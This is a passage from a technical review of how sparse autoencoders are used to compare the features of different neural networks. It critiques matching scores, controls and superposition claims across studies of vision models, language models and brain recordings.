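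Two latents can pass the usual threshold for a match even though they respond most strongly to different points. If the columns of eight latents are spread evenly around a circle, any other evenly spread set of eight has a column within 22.5 degrees of each of them, so every latent has a match with a cosine of at least 0.92. In a region with more dimensions, the columns could be farther apart, and the cosines would be lower.

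Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related idea with synthetic data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 had their own directions and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Sharing a plane cannot fully explain this low rate, because a match requires a cosine of only 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and nearly all of 20 directions scattered over a plane would have a match that close. Many of these latents probably pointed partly out of the plane or were hardly used, since a few latents are enough to represent every point in the plane.

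Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment shows how such instability can arise, but not that all unstable latents in real networks have this cause.

### Agreement does not guarantee a true feature

A latent that recurs across seeds is more likely to be a real feature. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on synthetic data with 512 known features in 256 dimensions. The better a latent matched one in the other autoencoder, the better it tended to match a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625.

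In some runs, however, about 15 latents per autoencoder closely matched latents in the other autoencoder but resembled no true feature. These latents were rarely active. Marks and colleagues then trained autoencoders together with a penalty for disagreement, which helped the autoencoders recover more of the true features. But when training rewards agreement, high agreement is no longer independent evidence that the latents are real.

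Researchers can use several seeds more safely by keeping only the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many separately trained autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and built a new autoencoder from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder. Experimenters could compare two networks using only such latents. A high score would show that the networks share the features that autoencoders find reliably, but not whether they share the rest.

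### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Agreement across seeds is a useful check partly because the partly random autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues do well on other common checks. The table gives their results for the BatchTopK design on Gemma-2-2B. In the version kept near its random start, the cosine similarity between each decoder column and its starting direction had to stay at or above 0.8. Probing measures how well a single latent identifies a property of a text, such as its language. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

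| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs. But their advantage was not statistically significant in about a third of the comparisons on probing and editing.

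The decoder that stays near its starting directions is only partly random. A column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that start. It can therefore move substantially towards a real feature, which may help to explain the decoder's good editing score. The frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and it did much worse on explained variance and editing. Its probing score is still a reason for caution about probing results, because among 73,728 latents some will track a given property by luck.

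Comparing sparse autoencoders across seeds would reveal a frozen random decoder, because even the best match for a given column among that many random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09. Li included frozen random decoders as a control in his test of output effects, and none of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed. No pairs passed when he shuffled the partners among trained latents, either.

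### Autoencoders on untrained networks

An autoencoder can also produce latents that seem meaningful from a network that has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and still obtained plausible automatic descriptions of the latents. This is probably because an untrained network's activations still depend on the input, so a latent can respond to particular words.

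When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on an untrained GPT-2, many latents again received high interpretability scores, but few reappeared across seeds. The share of latents that reappeared therefore distinguished the trained network from the untrained one, while the interpretability scores did not.

That result concerns decoder cosines within one network, and it may not carry over to comparisons between networks, which must rely on activations. Two untrained networks given the same text receive the same words in the same positions. If their autoencoders both learn latents for common words, those latents will be active together even though neither network has learned anything. An experimenter who finds matching latents in two trained networks should therefore repeat the procedure on two untrained ones, and count only the excess over the untrained result as evidence of learned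 features.

The autoencoders used to compare networks should all have different seeds, so that shared starting weights cannot produce matches. Each network needs at least two autoencoders, because their agreement with each other gives a ceiling for judging a low score between networks. A control with frozen random decoders shows how high the score can rise when the latents' directions are not learned.

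## Tests on vision networks and on predicting brain responses

Nobody knows the true features of a full-scale network, so tests on such networks can only show whether the scores change as they should if the networks share hidden features. Longon and colleagues ran this test on two image classifiers, ResNet50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer that divides each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels). They trained pairs of each on ImageNet from different seeds and compared the networks in each pair at an intermediate layer and a deep layer.

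For each ResNet50 filter, the comparison used only the value at the centre of the image. Longon and colleagues trained a separate TopK autoencoder for each network and layer, making 300 passes through the ImageNet training images. They then computed the soft-matching score on the 50,000 validation images, first for neurons and then for latents.

Using latents raised the score at ResNet50's deep layer and at both ViT layers, but lowered it at ResNet50's intermediate layer.

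The increases in the ViT are weak evidence of superposition. In the brain experiment described below, the ViT activations come from the residual stream, at the output of a transformer block. If the seed comparison used the same kind of output, a rotation alone could explain why the neurons matched poorly. An autoencoder that finds the same directions in both networks would then raise the score even if neither network had more features than neurons. ResNet50 applies a ReLU to each unit at the end of a block, so the increase at its deep layer is stronger evidence of superposition.

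A rotation could still explain part of that increase. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared copies of four convolutional networks, including ResNet50, trained from different seeds. The best rotation aligned two copies nearly as well as the best unrestricted linear map. Randomly rotating one ResNet50's units usually reduced matching. The original units scored 181 percent higher than the rotated ones in one layer but only 3 percent higher in another.

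An autoencoder with no more latents than neurons would help separate the two explanations. It could undo a rotation, but it could not give every feature its own latent if features outnumbered neurons. If it raised the matching score as much as a larger autoencoder did, superposition would not be needed to explain the increase.

### Why the result might depend on depth

Longon and colleagues suggest that deeper layers represent more complex features, which are active less often and so are easier to store in superposition. ResNet50's intermediate layer may have simpler features that are already well separated, in which case an autoencoder would have little to disentangle and its errors would lower the score.

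Alternatively, neurons in the intermediate layer may match too well for latents to improve on them. Kapoor and colleagues, who also used the centre position, found that matching was highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth. In ResNet50 the score ranged from 0.79 in the best layer to 0.23 in the worst. If latents matched at 0.5 in every layer, using them would lower the score in the best layer and raise it in the worst. This would happen even if the neurons in the deeper layer matched poorly for some reason other than superposition.

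Li's experiments on output effects give some evidence that autoencoders may also be less reliable in intermediate layers. Paired latents from different seeds had close directions far less often in the middle layer of DINOv2 than in the late layers of DINOv2 and SigLIP. The codes in the middle layer were also the least sparse, with an average of 552 active latents per image position, compared with 223 and 76 in the late layers.

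These settings differ in more than depth. For example, the autoencoders for the late DINOv2 layer had half as many latents. Even so, given the numbers, the drop in ResNet50 may instead mean that its intermediate features are in superposition but not sparse enough for an autoencoder to recover.

Several experiments could test the explanation by depth:

- Training two autoencoders on the same network at each layer would show how much of the drop is due to autoencoder error.
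- Training ResNet50s with narrower intermediate layers would force more features to share neurons. Latents should then begin to match better than neurons there, provided the features stay sparse enough to recover.
- Testing every layer would show whether the benefit really grows with depth, which two layers per network cannot establish.

### Regression between seeds

When Longon and colleagues repeated their ridge regressions on the image networks, latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than neurons did, as we would expect if the autoencoder had separated the features. A rotation cannot explain this improvement, because rotating the inputs to a linear regression does not change its predictions.

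Predicting latents from latents always gave lower scores than predicting neurons from neurons in these image networks. In the earlier calculation for toy networks, mediocre autoencoders gave the same combination of better matching and worse latent-to-latent regression. The results at ResNet50's deep layer and in the ViT could therefore mean that the autoencoders recovered shared features with sizeable errors. They could also mean that the latents were better inputs for a regression but did not correspond to the networks' features.

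There is some reason to expect sizeable errors. The ResNet50 autoencoders were trained on only about 1.3 million distinct activation vectors, one from each ImageNet training image, repeated 300 times. On GPT-2, the share of latents that failed to recur across seeds was still falling after 10 million tokens.

Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders might have constructed new representations instead of disentangling existing ones.

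### Predicting brain responses

The same regression can predict a brain's responses from a network's activations. Longon and colleagues used the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI records changes related to blood flow in small volumes of the brain called voxels, here 1.8 millimetres wide. The researchers analysed data from the four people who had seen all 10,000 of their photographs three times, and averaged each voxel's responses over the three viewings. They used 7,000 to 9,000 voxels per person from the higher-level ventral stream, a part of the visual system involved in recognising objects.

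This experiment used activations from a late layer of each of two standard pretrained networks, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, from the software library torchvision. It did not compare networks trained from different seeds. The brain recordings stayed in their original form because there were too few to train a reliable autoencoder on voxels.

For the first participant, replacing neurons with latents improved prediction by 13.9 percent for ResNet50 and 3.5 percent for the ViT. These appear to be relative increases, so if the neurons scored 0.50, the latents would score about 0.57 for ResNet50 and 0.52 for the ViT. The scores are correlations divided by the average noise ceiling, which estimates how well any model could predict such noisy responses. The divisor is the same for neurons and latents, so it does not affect the relative increase.

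The figures of 13.9 and 3.5 percent come from one participant. Longon and colleagues describe the results for the other three as highly consistent with these, but show them only in plots. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, they also report better brain prediction but give no percentages.

The result was consistent across participants, so it is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one brain. Most of the photographs also differed from person to person. But all four analyses used the same networks and autoencoders, so they do not show whether the improvement would recur with new ones. The difference between 13.9 and 3.5 percent also does not measure how much superposition each network has, because it depends partly on how well the neurons predicted the voxels and how good each autoencoder was.

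A linear map from the latents predicts voxel responses better than one from the original activations. Longon and colleagues conclude that the latents are more "neurally plausible", which is a stronger claim than the result supports. A voxel's signal reflects a very large number of neurons, so it could vary smoothly with many image properties without separately representing any of the network's features.

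Comparing single latents with single voxels would be more specific. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) makes this comparison for six vision models, using autoencoders and the same brain data. The autoencoders have 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, so the best latent could match a voxel better than the best neuron does simply because there are more latents to choose from. Such an advantage would count as evidence of superposition only if it were larger than this effect could explain.

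### No improvement for language

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) found in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* that latents predicted brain responses about as well as ordinary activations, but not better. Eight people listened to 200 sentences during fMRI. The researchers predicted the brain responses from the language model Gemma-2-2B, using either its 2,304-dimensional residual stream or one of two existing autoencoders with about 16,000 and 32,000 latents. The larger autoencoder did about as well as the residual stream, and the smaller one did somewhat worse. All three predicted the responses better than a control that used features from mismatched sentences.

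A much wider, nonlinear code therefore does not always improve prediction. This counts against the simplest form of the objection that the improvement for vision comes from the extra latents. But the two studies are hard to compare. Lepori and colleagues averaged each latent over a whole sentence, which mixes information from different words. They also first selected a small set of latents for each voxel, about 18 on average for the larger autoencoder. They used only 200 sentences, so they had little chance of detecting the effects of rare features.

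The latents that best predicted brain responses captured the most general information in the language model. Superposition should matter most for sparse, specific features. If most of the predictable brain signal comes from general features, disentangling may barely improve predictions, even in a model with a lot of superposition.

### DINO and CLIP

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) tested two pretrained vision models in *Measuring the Representational Alignment of Neural Systems in Superposition*, a version of their work on linear measures. DINO learned from images alone and CLIP from images paired with text. Because these are different models rather than different seeds of one model, they probably differ in some of their features as well as in how they arrange them. The evaluation covers only vision, although one circulated version of the abstract mentions language models.

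Liu and colleagues recorded the class token's activations on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The class token is an extra position in a vision transformer that collects information about the whole image. For each pair of layers, they trained TopK autoencoders on 40,000 of the images, with twice as many latents as the layer had neurons and 64 latents active at once. On the other 10,000 images, they used ordinary linear regression to predict one layer's activations from the other layer's activations or latents. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

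The study covered 630 pairs of layers, with two results for each. In most cases, the latents gave better predictions than the raw activations. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that pretrained networks arrange their features differently and that autoencoders partly undo the difference.

The number of pairs, 630, doesn't match the paper's description of comparing DINO and CLIP at corresponding layers, which would give far fewer. The paper used two sets of activations per layer from CLIP and one from DINO. If both models have twelve layers, that makes 36 sets, which can form exactly 630 pairs. Only 288 of those would compare CLIP with DINO, and the other 342 would compare two sets from the same model.

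A model computes its later layers from its earlier ones through nonlinear steps. In comparisons within one model, we therefore expect a nonlinear code to predict a later layer better than a linear map does, with or without superposition. Separate results for the 288 pairs between models would show how much this advantage affects the results.

### Latents trained to predict the other network

The more serious problem is that Liu and colleagues trained the two autoencoders together. Let $z_a = \mathrm{TopK}(E_a y_a)$ be the code for layer $a$, and let $D_a$ be the matrix that decodes it. The training loss, up to constant factors, is

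$$\lVert y_a - D_a z_a\rVert^2 + \lVert y_b - D_b z_b\rVert^2 + \lVert y_b - D_b z_a\rVert^2 + \lVert y_a - D_a z_b\rVert^2.$$

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction losses. The third measures how badly a linear map of $a$'s latents predicts $b$'s activations, which is almost exactly what the final test measures. The fourth does the same in the other direction.

The study therefore compares a linear map from $y_a$ to $y_b$ with a small nonlinear network trained to make the same prediction. Suppose a neuron in $b$ is active only when two neurons in $a$ are both strongly active. A linear map from $a$ can only approximate this. Joint training favors latents that respond to the combination, even if they are of little use for reconstructing $a$. The score would then rise even if the autoencoder had not separated any features in superposition.

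Testing on 10,000 new images shows that the latents did not just memorise the training images, but the autoencoders still had the advantage of being trained for the task. Having to reconstruct both layers with at most 64 active latents made the task harder, so success was not guaranteed. A better test would leave out the last two terms and train each autoencoder alone, as Liu and colleagues did in their simulations with known features.

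They also ran what they call a positive control, in which the regression predicted the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The reconstructions are sparse combinations of decoder columns by construction, so the theory should apply to them. The latents again usually gave better predictions. But joint training encourages both encoders to produce codes that work with the same decoders, so this version of the test is even easier. The control shows that the procedure works on data of the assumed form, but not that the original activations have that form.

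Joint training does not force models to share every latent. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained a common code for several vision models and still found latents that were active only for DINOv2, including some related to depth and viewing angle, and others specific to SigLIP. These differences are fairly convincing because they appeared even though the training favoured a common code. A shared latent is weaker evidence of similarity, since the training may have produced the agreement. Li accordingly describes a jointly trained code as aligning concepts "by construction".

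### What a wider, nonlinear code can do by itself

Longon and colleagues avoided the problem of joint training because they did not use the other network or the brain data to train their autoencoders. Their regressions still have the more general problem that latents are a wider, nonlinear recoding of the neurons.

The improvement has to come from the nonlinear step, which sets most latents to zero. If every latent were just a weighted sum of the neurons, an unpenalised linear regression could make the same predictions directly from the neurons, however many latents there were.

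A layer with one neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose its activation $y$ follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the target is $|y|$. Linear regression from $y$ explains none of the target's variance. A TopK autoencoder with two latents and $k = 1$ can reconstruct $y$ perfectly by using one latent for positive values and the other for negative values. The latents sum to $|y|$, so linear regression from them explains all the variance.

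This result has two possible interpretations. The neuron might store two features that are never active together, as in the earlier example $h = f_1 - f_2$, and the autoencoder has separated them. Or it might represent one quantity, such as how much brighter or darker an image is than average, which the autoencoder has split into one feature for brighter images and another for darker ones. The regression score is 1 in both cases.

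The same difficulty arises with real networks, where the target might be a neuron in another network or a voxel. Better prediction shows that the target depends on the source activations in a nonlinear way that the latents capture. Superposition is one possible reason for that dependence.

The table lists the main alternative explanations and the controls that address them.

| Alternative explanation | Control | ResNet50 and ViT | DINO and CLIP |
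|---|---|---|---|
| Latents learned to predict the other network | Train each autoencoder alone | yes | no |
| Autoencoders memorised the images | Test on new images | yes | yes |
| More units and more zeros raise the score | Use an untrained autoencoder | yes | no |
| Latents follow the directions of greatest variance | Train an autoencoder on matched noise | no | no |
| Any trained nonlinear code would help | Train an equally wide code without sparsity | no | no |
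| Autoencoder errors hide shared features | Train two autoencoders per network | no | no |
| Both networks respond to the same images, whatever they have learned | Repeat the test on untrained networks | no | no |

Longon and colleagues' comparison with an untrained autoencoder cannot show whether training on the activations helps by finding features or for some other reason. The tests on toy networks have the same limitation.

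Li used a control that comes closer to this, training some autoencoders on random noise with the same covariance as the real activations. The noise varies most in the same directions as the activations but contains no sparse features. In SigLIP, these autoencoders left 10.6 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 9.6 percent for autoencoders trained on real activations and 14.0 percent for frozen random decoders. Autoencoders trained on noise can therefore fit a layer well without learning any of its sparse features.

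The same control would be useful in the regressions between seeds and on brain data. If latents trained on noise improved prediction as much as ordinary latents, the improvement would not be evidence of recovered features. If ordinary latents did clearly better, they would have to capture something beyond the covariance of the activations. That could still be a nonlinear property unrelated to superposition, so the tests also need a code of the same width trained without sparsity.

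Untrained networks would provide a different baseline. Kapoor and colleagues found that the units of untrained networks matched less well than those of trained ones, but the earlier study of ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 found the reverse at most widths. The two studies used different images and matching scores, so the baseline has to be measured with the same procedure as the result.

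## Tests on language models

If superposition hides shared features, latents from two models trained with different seeds should match better than neurons from the same layer do. Bricken and colleagues made this comparison in 2023. In *Towards Universality* (2025), Wang, Ge and colleagues also compared latents with neurons, but took the latents and neurons from different parts of the networks. The other cross-model studies below compare only latents, so they can show that models share latents, but not that superposition hid this similarity in neuron-level comparisons.

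### Two one-layer transformers

Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Each had a single MLP with 512 ReLU neurons. They trained a separate autoencoder with 4,096 latents on each network's MLP activations, and matched every latent in one autoencoder to the latent in the other whose activations correlated with it most. The median correlation between matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way.

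This is what the argument predicts, and the ReLU makes a rotation a less likely explanation here than in the residual stream. But each latent had 4,096 candidate partners, while each neuron had 512. This difference matters more because latents are sparse, so most pairs have a correlation near zero and a few have a very high one. If each candidate had a 1 in 5,000 chance of responding to the same few contexts, the chance of finding such a partner would be 10 percent among 512 candidates and 56 percent among 4,096. If the correlations between unrelated units instead followed a bell curve, the difference would matter little, since the best of 4,096 is typically only about a fifth higher than the best of 512. That would raise 0.46 to at most 0.55.

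A fair baseline would keep the number of units and their sparsity but remove the learned features, for example by using random encoders with equally few active latents. Another useful test would match latents between autoencoders with only 512 latents, which Bricken and colleagues also trained. If these latents matched much better than the 512 neurons, the improvement could not come from having more candidates. It would not require superposition either, since undoing a rotation could be enough to produce it.

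Bricken and colleagues tested what an autoencoder finds in a network without learned structure by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in one transformer and training an autoencoder on the result. Many of its latents responded to single tokens such as "file" or "nature", and most of the others made little sense. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone provides. The median match between two such shuffled transformers would give an untrained baseline to compare with the 0.72.

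### The same inputs but different output weights

Two latents whose activations are correlated tend to be active at the same time, but they may not do the same thing. In a one-layer transformer, we can approximate what a latent does by its output weights, which give how much it raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Bricken and colleagues found a pair of latents whose activations had a correlation of 0.98 but whose output weights were negatively correlated. Both latents respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and predict the full stop that comes next.

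Their explanation is that only the full stop has a large weight in both networks. The other weights look like interference, which training may not correct if other parts of the network already make those tokens very unlikely. A correlation over the whole vocabulary counts every token equally. With 50,000 tokens, a full-stop weight fifty times the typical size would add only about 0.05 to the correlation, so a slight negative relationship among the remaining tokens could outweigh it.

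Bricken and colleagues therefore used a measure that ignores irrelevant tokens. At each position in a text, they multiplied each latent's activation by its output weight for the token that came next. Latents that were active together usually also scored similarly on this measure, so they helped to predict the same tokens.

Different arrangements of features could produce this pattern, because a feature whose direction overlaps with different features in each network will have different unwanted effects on the output. A pair of latents for Arabic script fits this explanation, with a correlation of 0.91 between their activations but only 0.23 between their output weights. However, errors in the decoder columns would also lower the correlation between output weights, so these examples are only weak evidence that the angles between features differ from seed to seed.

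### Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which carries information forward in a fixed-size memory instead of using attention. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after every block, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. They then used one million tokens to find each Pythia latent's best match among the roughly 590,000 Mamba latents across all layers.

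The average best correlation was 0.681. More than a quarter of the Pythia latents had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba latent, and over 55 percent had one above 0.7. When Wang and colleagues replaced Mamba's autoencoders with random ones that had the same number of latents and the same sparsity, the average was below about 0.2. The large number of latents available to match therefore cannot explain most of the score.

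To find out how much of the mismatch came from the autoencoders, Wang and colleagues trained a second set on the same Pythia model. The average best correlation between the two sets was 0.806, which serves as a ceiling. They also compared Pythia with a second Pythia that had different starting weights and data order, and got 0.725. The Mamba comparison falls 0.319 short of 1. Of this, 0.194 already appears within a single network, the new starting weights and data order add 0.081, and the change of architecture adds only 0.044. The last figure may be slightly too low, because Mamba has twice as many candidates for a match as the second Pythia.

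The table shows that the scores depend on the autoencoders and the models. Its last column gives the score for two Pythia models divided by the ceiling.

| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythias | Same Pythia, two autoencoder seeds | Two Pythias relative to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 | 90% |
| Twice as many latents | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 92% |
| Stronger sparsity penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 | 92% |
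| TopK autoencoders | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 94% |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 96% |

The ratio varies much less than the scores. Most features that autoencoders reliably find in one Pythia are also found in the other. The ratio doesn't cover features that the autoencoders miss. The scores also depend on the text used. The first version of the paper (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used a different collection of web pages and reported 0.74 for Mamba, 0.76 for the second Pythia and 0.81 for the ceiling.

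Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rate how complex each latent was, and found that simpler latents tended to have better matches. Those with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens. Pythia and Mamba split text into the same tokens, so such latents might match even between untrained models, and a random autoencoder does not control for this. However, the matches tend to lie at the same relative depth. For instance, latents in Pythia's sixth layer usually match latents around Mamba's twelfth. There would be less reason to expect this if the models shared only the input.

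More complex latents pose the opposite problem. Two latents may respond to the same theme but more strongly to different examples of it, so their correlation is between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues could not distinguish such pairs from pairs of truly different features, so they could not identify any feature that only one architecture has.

### Why the neuron scores do not settle the matter

Neurons matched far less well than latents in the Pythia–Mamba comparison. The neurons' best correlations averaged 0.291, against 0.078 for a random baseline, and fewer than 15 percent had a match above 0.4. This resembles the result of Bricken and colleagues, but here the latents came from the residual stream, while the neurons came from Pythia's MLPs and from the Mamba gates that control what each block writes to the stream.

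The low neuron score could therefore mean that these two kinds of units have different functions. Wang and colleagues say that Mamba has hardly any counterpart to MLP neurons. The high latent score could also arise without superposition, because the residual streams might differ only by a rotation, as McCann proposed for Pythia-70m.

Comparing two Pythia seeds would avoid the difference in architecture. Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1.26 percent of the neurons in Pythia-160M were universal, while the latents of two such models match at 90 percent of the ceiling. These percentages measure different things, because Gurnee and colleagues counted neurons above a threshold after subtracting a baseline. A direct test would train autoencoders on the MLP activations of both seeds and score latents and neurons in the same way.

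### A high percentage without a baseline

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, reported that 99.98 percent of Mamba-130M's latents align with a latent in Pythia-70M. They recorded only whether each latent was active on each of 10 million tokens. They gave each pair of latents a Jaccard score, which is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. A latent counted as aligned if its best score was above 0.35.

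Each of the 12,288 latents had a best score between 0.23 and 0.41, so none had a close match by the usual standards. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after looking at this range and acknowledge that they had no random baseline. Such a baseline might be high, because two unrelated latents that are each active on 55 percent of tokens have a Jaccard score of 0.38. The scores might fall in such a narrow range if the Mamba autoencoder's latents were active on a large share of tokens, but then the latents would not be sparse enough to isolate features. The result is therefore weak evidence even for shared latents.

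### Comparing the directions of matched latents

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether matched latents are also arranged in the same way. They paired each latent in one model with the most correlated latent in another model, then compared the decoder columns of the paired latents. They used two measures that ignore rotation, because the columns of the two models lie in different spaces.

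The first was RSA, which is high if two latents with nearby directions in one model have partners with nearby directions in the other. This is close to the direct test of angles that is needed, given the argument about linear measures, although Lan and colleagues mostly used it to compare models of different sizes, not models trained from different seeds. The second was SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis), which keeps the directions along which each model's columns vary most and measures how well the two sets correlate.

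For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195. When Lan and colleagues paired the same latents at random, the scores fell to 0.009 and 0.0004, so random pairing does not explain the original scores. But with thousands of pairs, even very slight agreement is enough to rule out random pairing, so the control does not show that the two geometries are largely the same.

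The reported SVCCA scores also appear to describe only the strongest direction in each set of latents. If a measure compares one fixed direction from each model, $n$ random pairs give an average absolute correlation of about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.07 for 126 pairs, 0.12 for 46 and 0.14 for 32. These values match the random scores that Lan and colleagues report for Pythia's latents about the calendar, nature and countries, respectively. Comparing several directions at once would have given higher random scores.

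RSA uses all the distances, so its low value is more informative about the angles, but autoencoder errors may account for much of the shortfall. Most feature directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the distances between them hardly vary, and small errors in the decoder columns can change which distances are larger. Lan and colleagues also compared Gemma-1-2B with a version further trained to follow instructions. These two models should share most of their angles, yet their RSA score was only 0.25. A score of 0.195 could therefore be close to the highest that these autoencoders allow, and it doesn't establish whether the angles agree.

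### What dropping latents does to the score

Before computing these scores, Lan and colleagues discarded most of the pairs, usually keeping between 10 and 30 percent. They removed latents that were most active on punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose strongest examples had no word in common. They also removed pairs in which several latents had been matched to the same partner.

Autoencoders miss features even on a single network, so some latents have no true partner, and pairing them anyway adds noise. In a test with two autoencoders on the same one-layer model, removing latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing latents for randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. In one comparison of Pythia models, removing matches in which several latents shared a partner raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35.

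After this filtering, however, the score measures only how similarly the latents with partners are arranged. Suppose 80 percent of latents have partners in one pair of networks and only 20 percent in another. If the latents with partners are arranged equally similarly in both cases, both pairs get the same score. Unit matching, by contrast, counts every unit, including those without a good match. Comparing a filtered score of 0.70 with a low neuron-matching score therefore does not show that the autoencoders uncovered hidden similarity, because dropping the worst-matched neurons would raise the neuron score too.

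The share of latents that remains is more relevant to how much two networks have in common, but it depends heavily on the autoencoders. Lan and colleagues kept 20 to 30 percent of the pairs with publicly available autoencoders, which were trained on about 8 billion tokens in Pythia's case, but only 2 to 4 percent with their own, which were trained on 100 million tokens. Two of their own autoencoders, trained on the same Pythia-70M with different seeds, had an average SVCCA of only 0.376 between matching layers. The text sample was also small, at 22,500 to 30,000 tokens in the main experiments. A latent that activates once in 10,000 tokens would do so only two or three times in such a sample, so its correlations are unreliable.

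Lan and colleagues tested an untrained network, but only against a trained one. They compared autoencoders trained on a Pythia-70M with random weights to autoencoders trained on the real Pythia-70M. Only about 1 percent of pairs survived the filters, and the scores were very low. This makes it less likely that the text alone produces similar geometry. Comparing two untrained networks with each other would be more convincing.

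### One set of latents for several models

An experimenter can also train a single set of latents for all the models, instead of matching separate sets afterwards. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 language models of about one billion parameters each. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers aligned stretches of text that were the same for all four.

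Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but latent 17, for example, is meant to stand for the same feature in every model. In about half of the training steps, the four encoders jointly determine which latents are active. In the rest, one randomly selected model's encoder determines this for all four. The loss measures how well each model's code reconstructs that model's activations and those of the other three.

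The shared latents explained 96.6 percent as much variance as separate autoencoders did. This can be evidence that the models' features really correspond, because the number of latents is limited. If the models had few features in common, most latents would be useful for only one model, leaving each model with fewer latents for its own features. Reconstruction should then have been much worse than it was.

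Training can also impose correspondence. When latents are selected jointly across models, each selected latent is active in all of them by construction, so its activations tend to correlate across models. This correlation can be misleading. Latents from SPARC, an earlier method, correlated more strongly across models than those from SharedSAE under joint selection, but less strongly when latents were selected separately for each model. With separate selection, SPARC's explained variance for Gemma-3 fell from 0.63 to 0.25, while SharedSAE's stayed at about 0.82.

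Selecting latents separately for each model removes only part of the problem, because training has already fitted each encoder to the other models as well. For example, one model might have separate features for cats and dogs, while another has a single feature for pets. The first model's encoder can add its cat and dog features together to produce a "pets" latent, which then looks like a shared feature. A shared latent therefore shows that an encoder can read the same information from both models, but not that both models represent it as one feature.

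Ognev and colleagues reduced this problem by training on three models, freezing the shared latents, and then fitting a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. On average, this explained about 98 percent as much variance in the fourth model's activations as an autoencoder trained on that model alone. The frozen latents could not adapt to the fourth model, so this is better evidence of common structure than the joint training. But the new encoder could still adapt to the latents. Repeating the procedure with the fourth model's activations paired with the wrong text would show how much of the 98 percent this adaptation can produce.

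Latents can also share a meaning without having the same effect. In SharedSAE, a description that clearly fitted a latent in one model usually fitted it in the others too, with correlations above 0.9. Scores for the latents' effects on the output had an average correlation of only 0.48, so Ognev and colleagues claim only partial functional agreement. For comparison, they also matched latents from separately trained autoencoders. The shared latents' correlations across models were 1.8 times as high. Training for agreement itself raises these correlations, apart from any real improvement in finding common features, so the gap does not measure how much similarity the separate autoencoders missed.

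### Shared latents by design, and differences that are not there

A related design, the crosscoder, computes one code from several sets of activations and has a decoder for each. Researchers mostly use it to find differences between models. If a latent's decoder column is long for one model and close to zero for another, they treat the latent as specific to the first model.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes a crosscoder for a model before and after alignment training, in which 6 percent of the latents have to be shared. The paper gives a sensible reason for this requirement: the crosscoder might otherwise explain common structure with latents that belong to only one model. But because the experimenter imposed those shared latents, their existence is not a finding.

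A crosscoder can also produce false differences, for example by splitting one common feature among several latents. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study language change, therefore trains a second crosscoder as a control, on the same data but with no systematic difference between the conditions. It counts a difference as real only if the main crosscoder has at least twice as many latents specific to one condition as the control does. Comparisons between seeds need two such controls, one for how many shared latents training creates and one for how many specific latents it creates.

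### When the reliable latents are neurons

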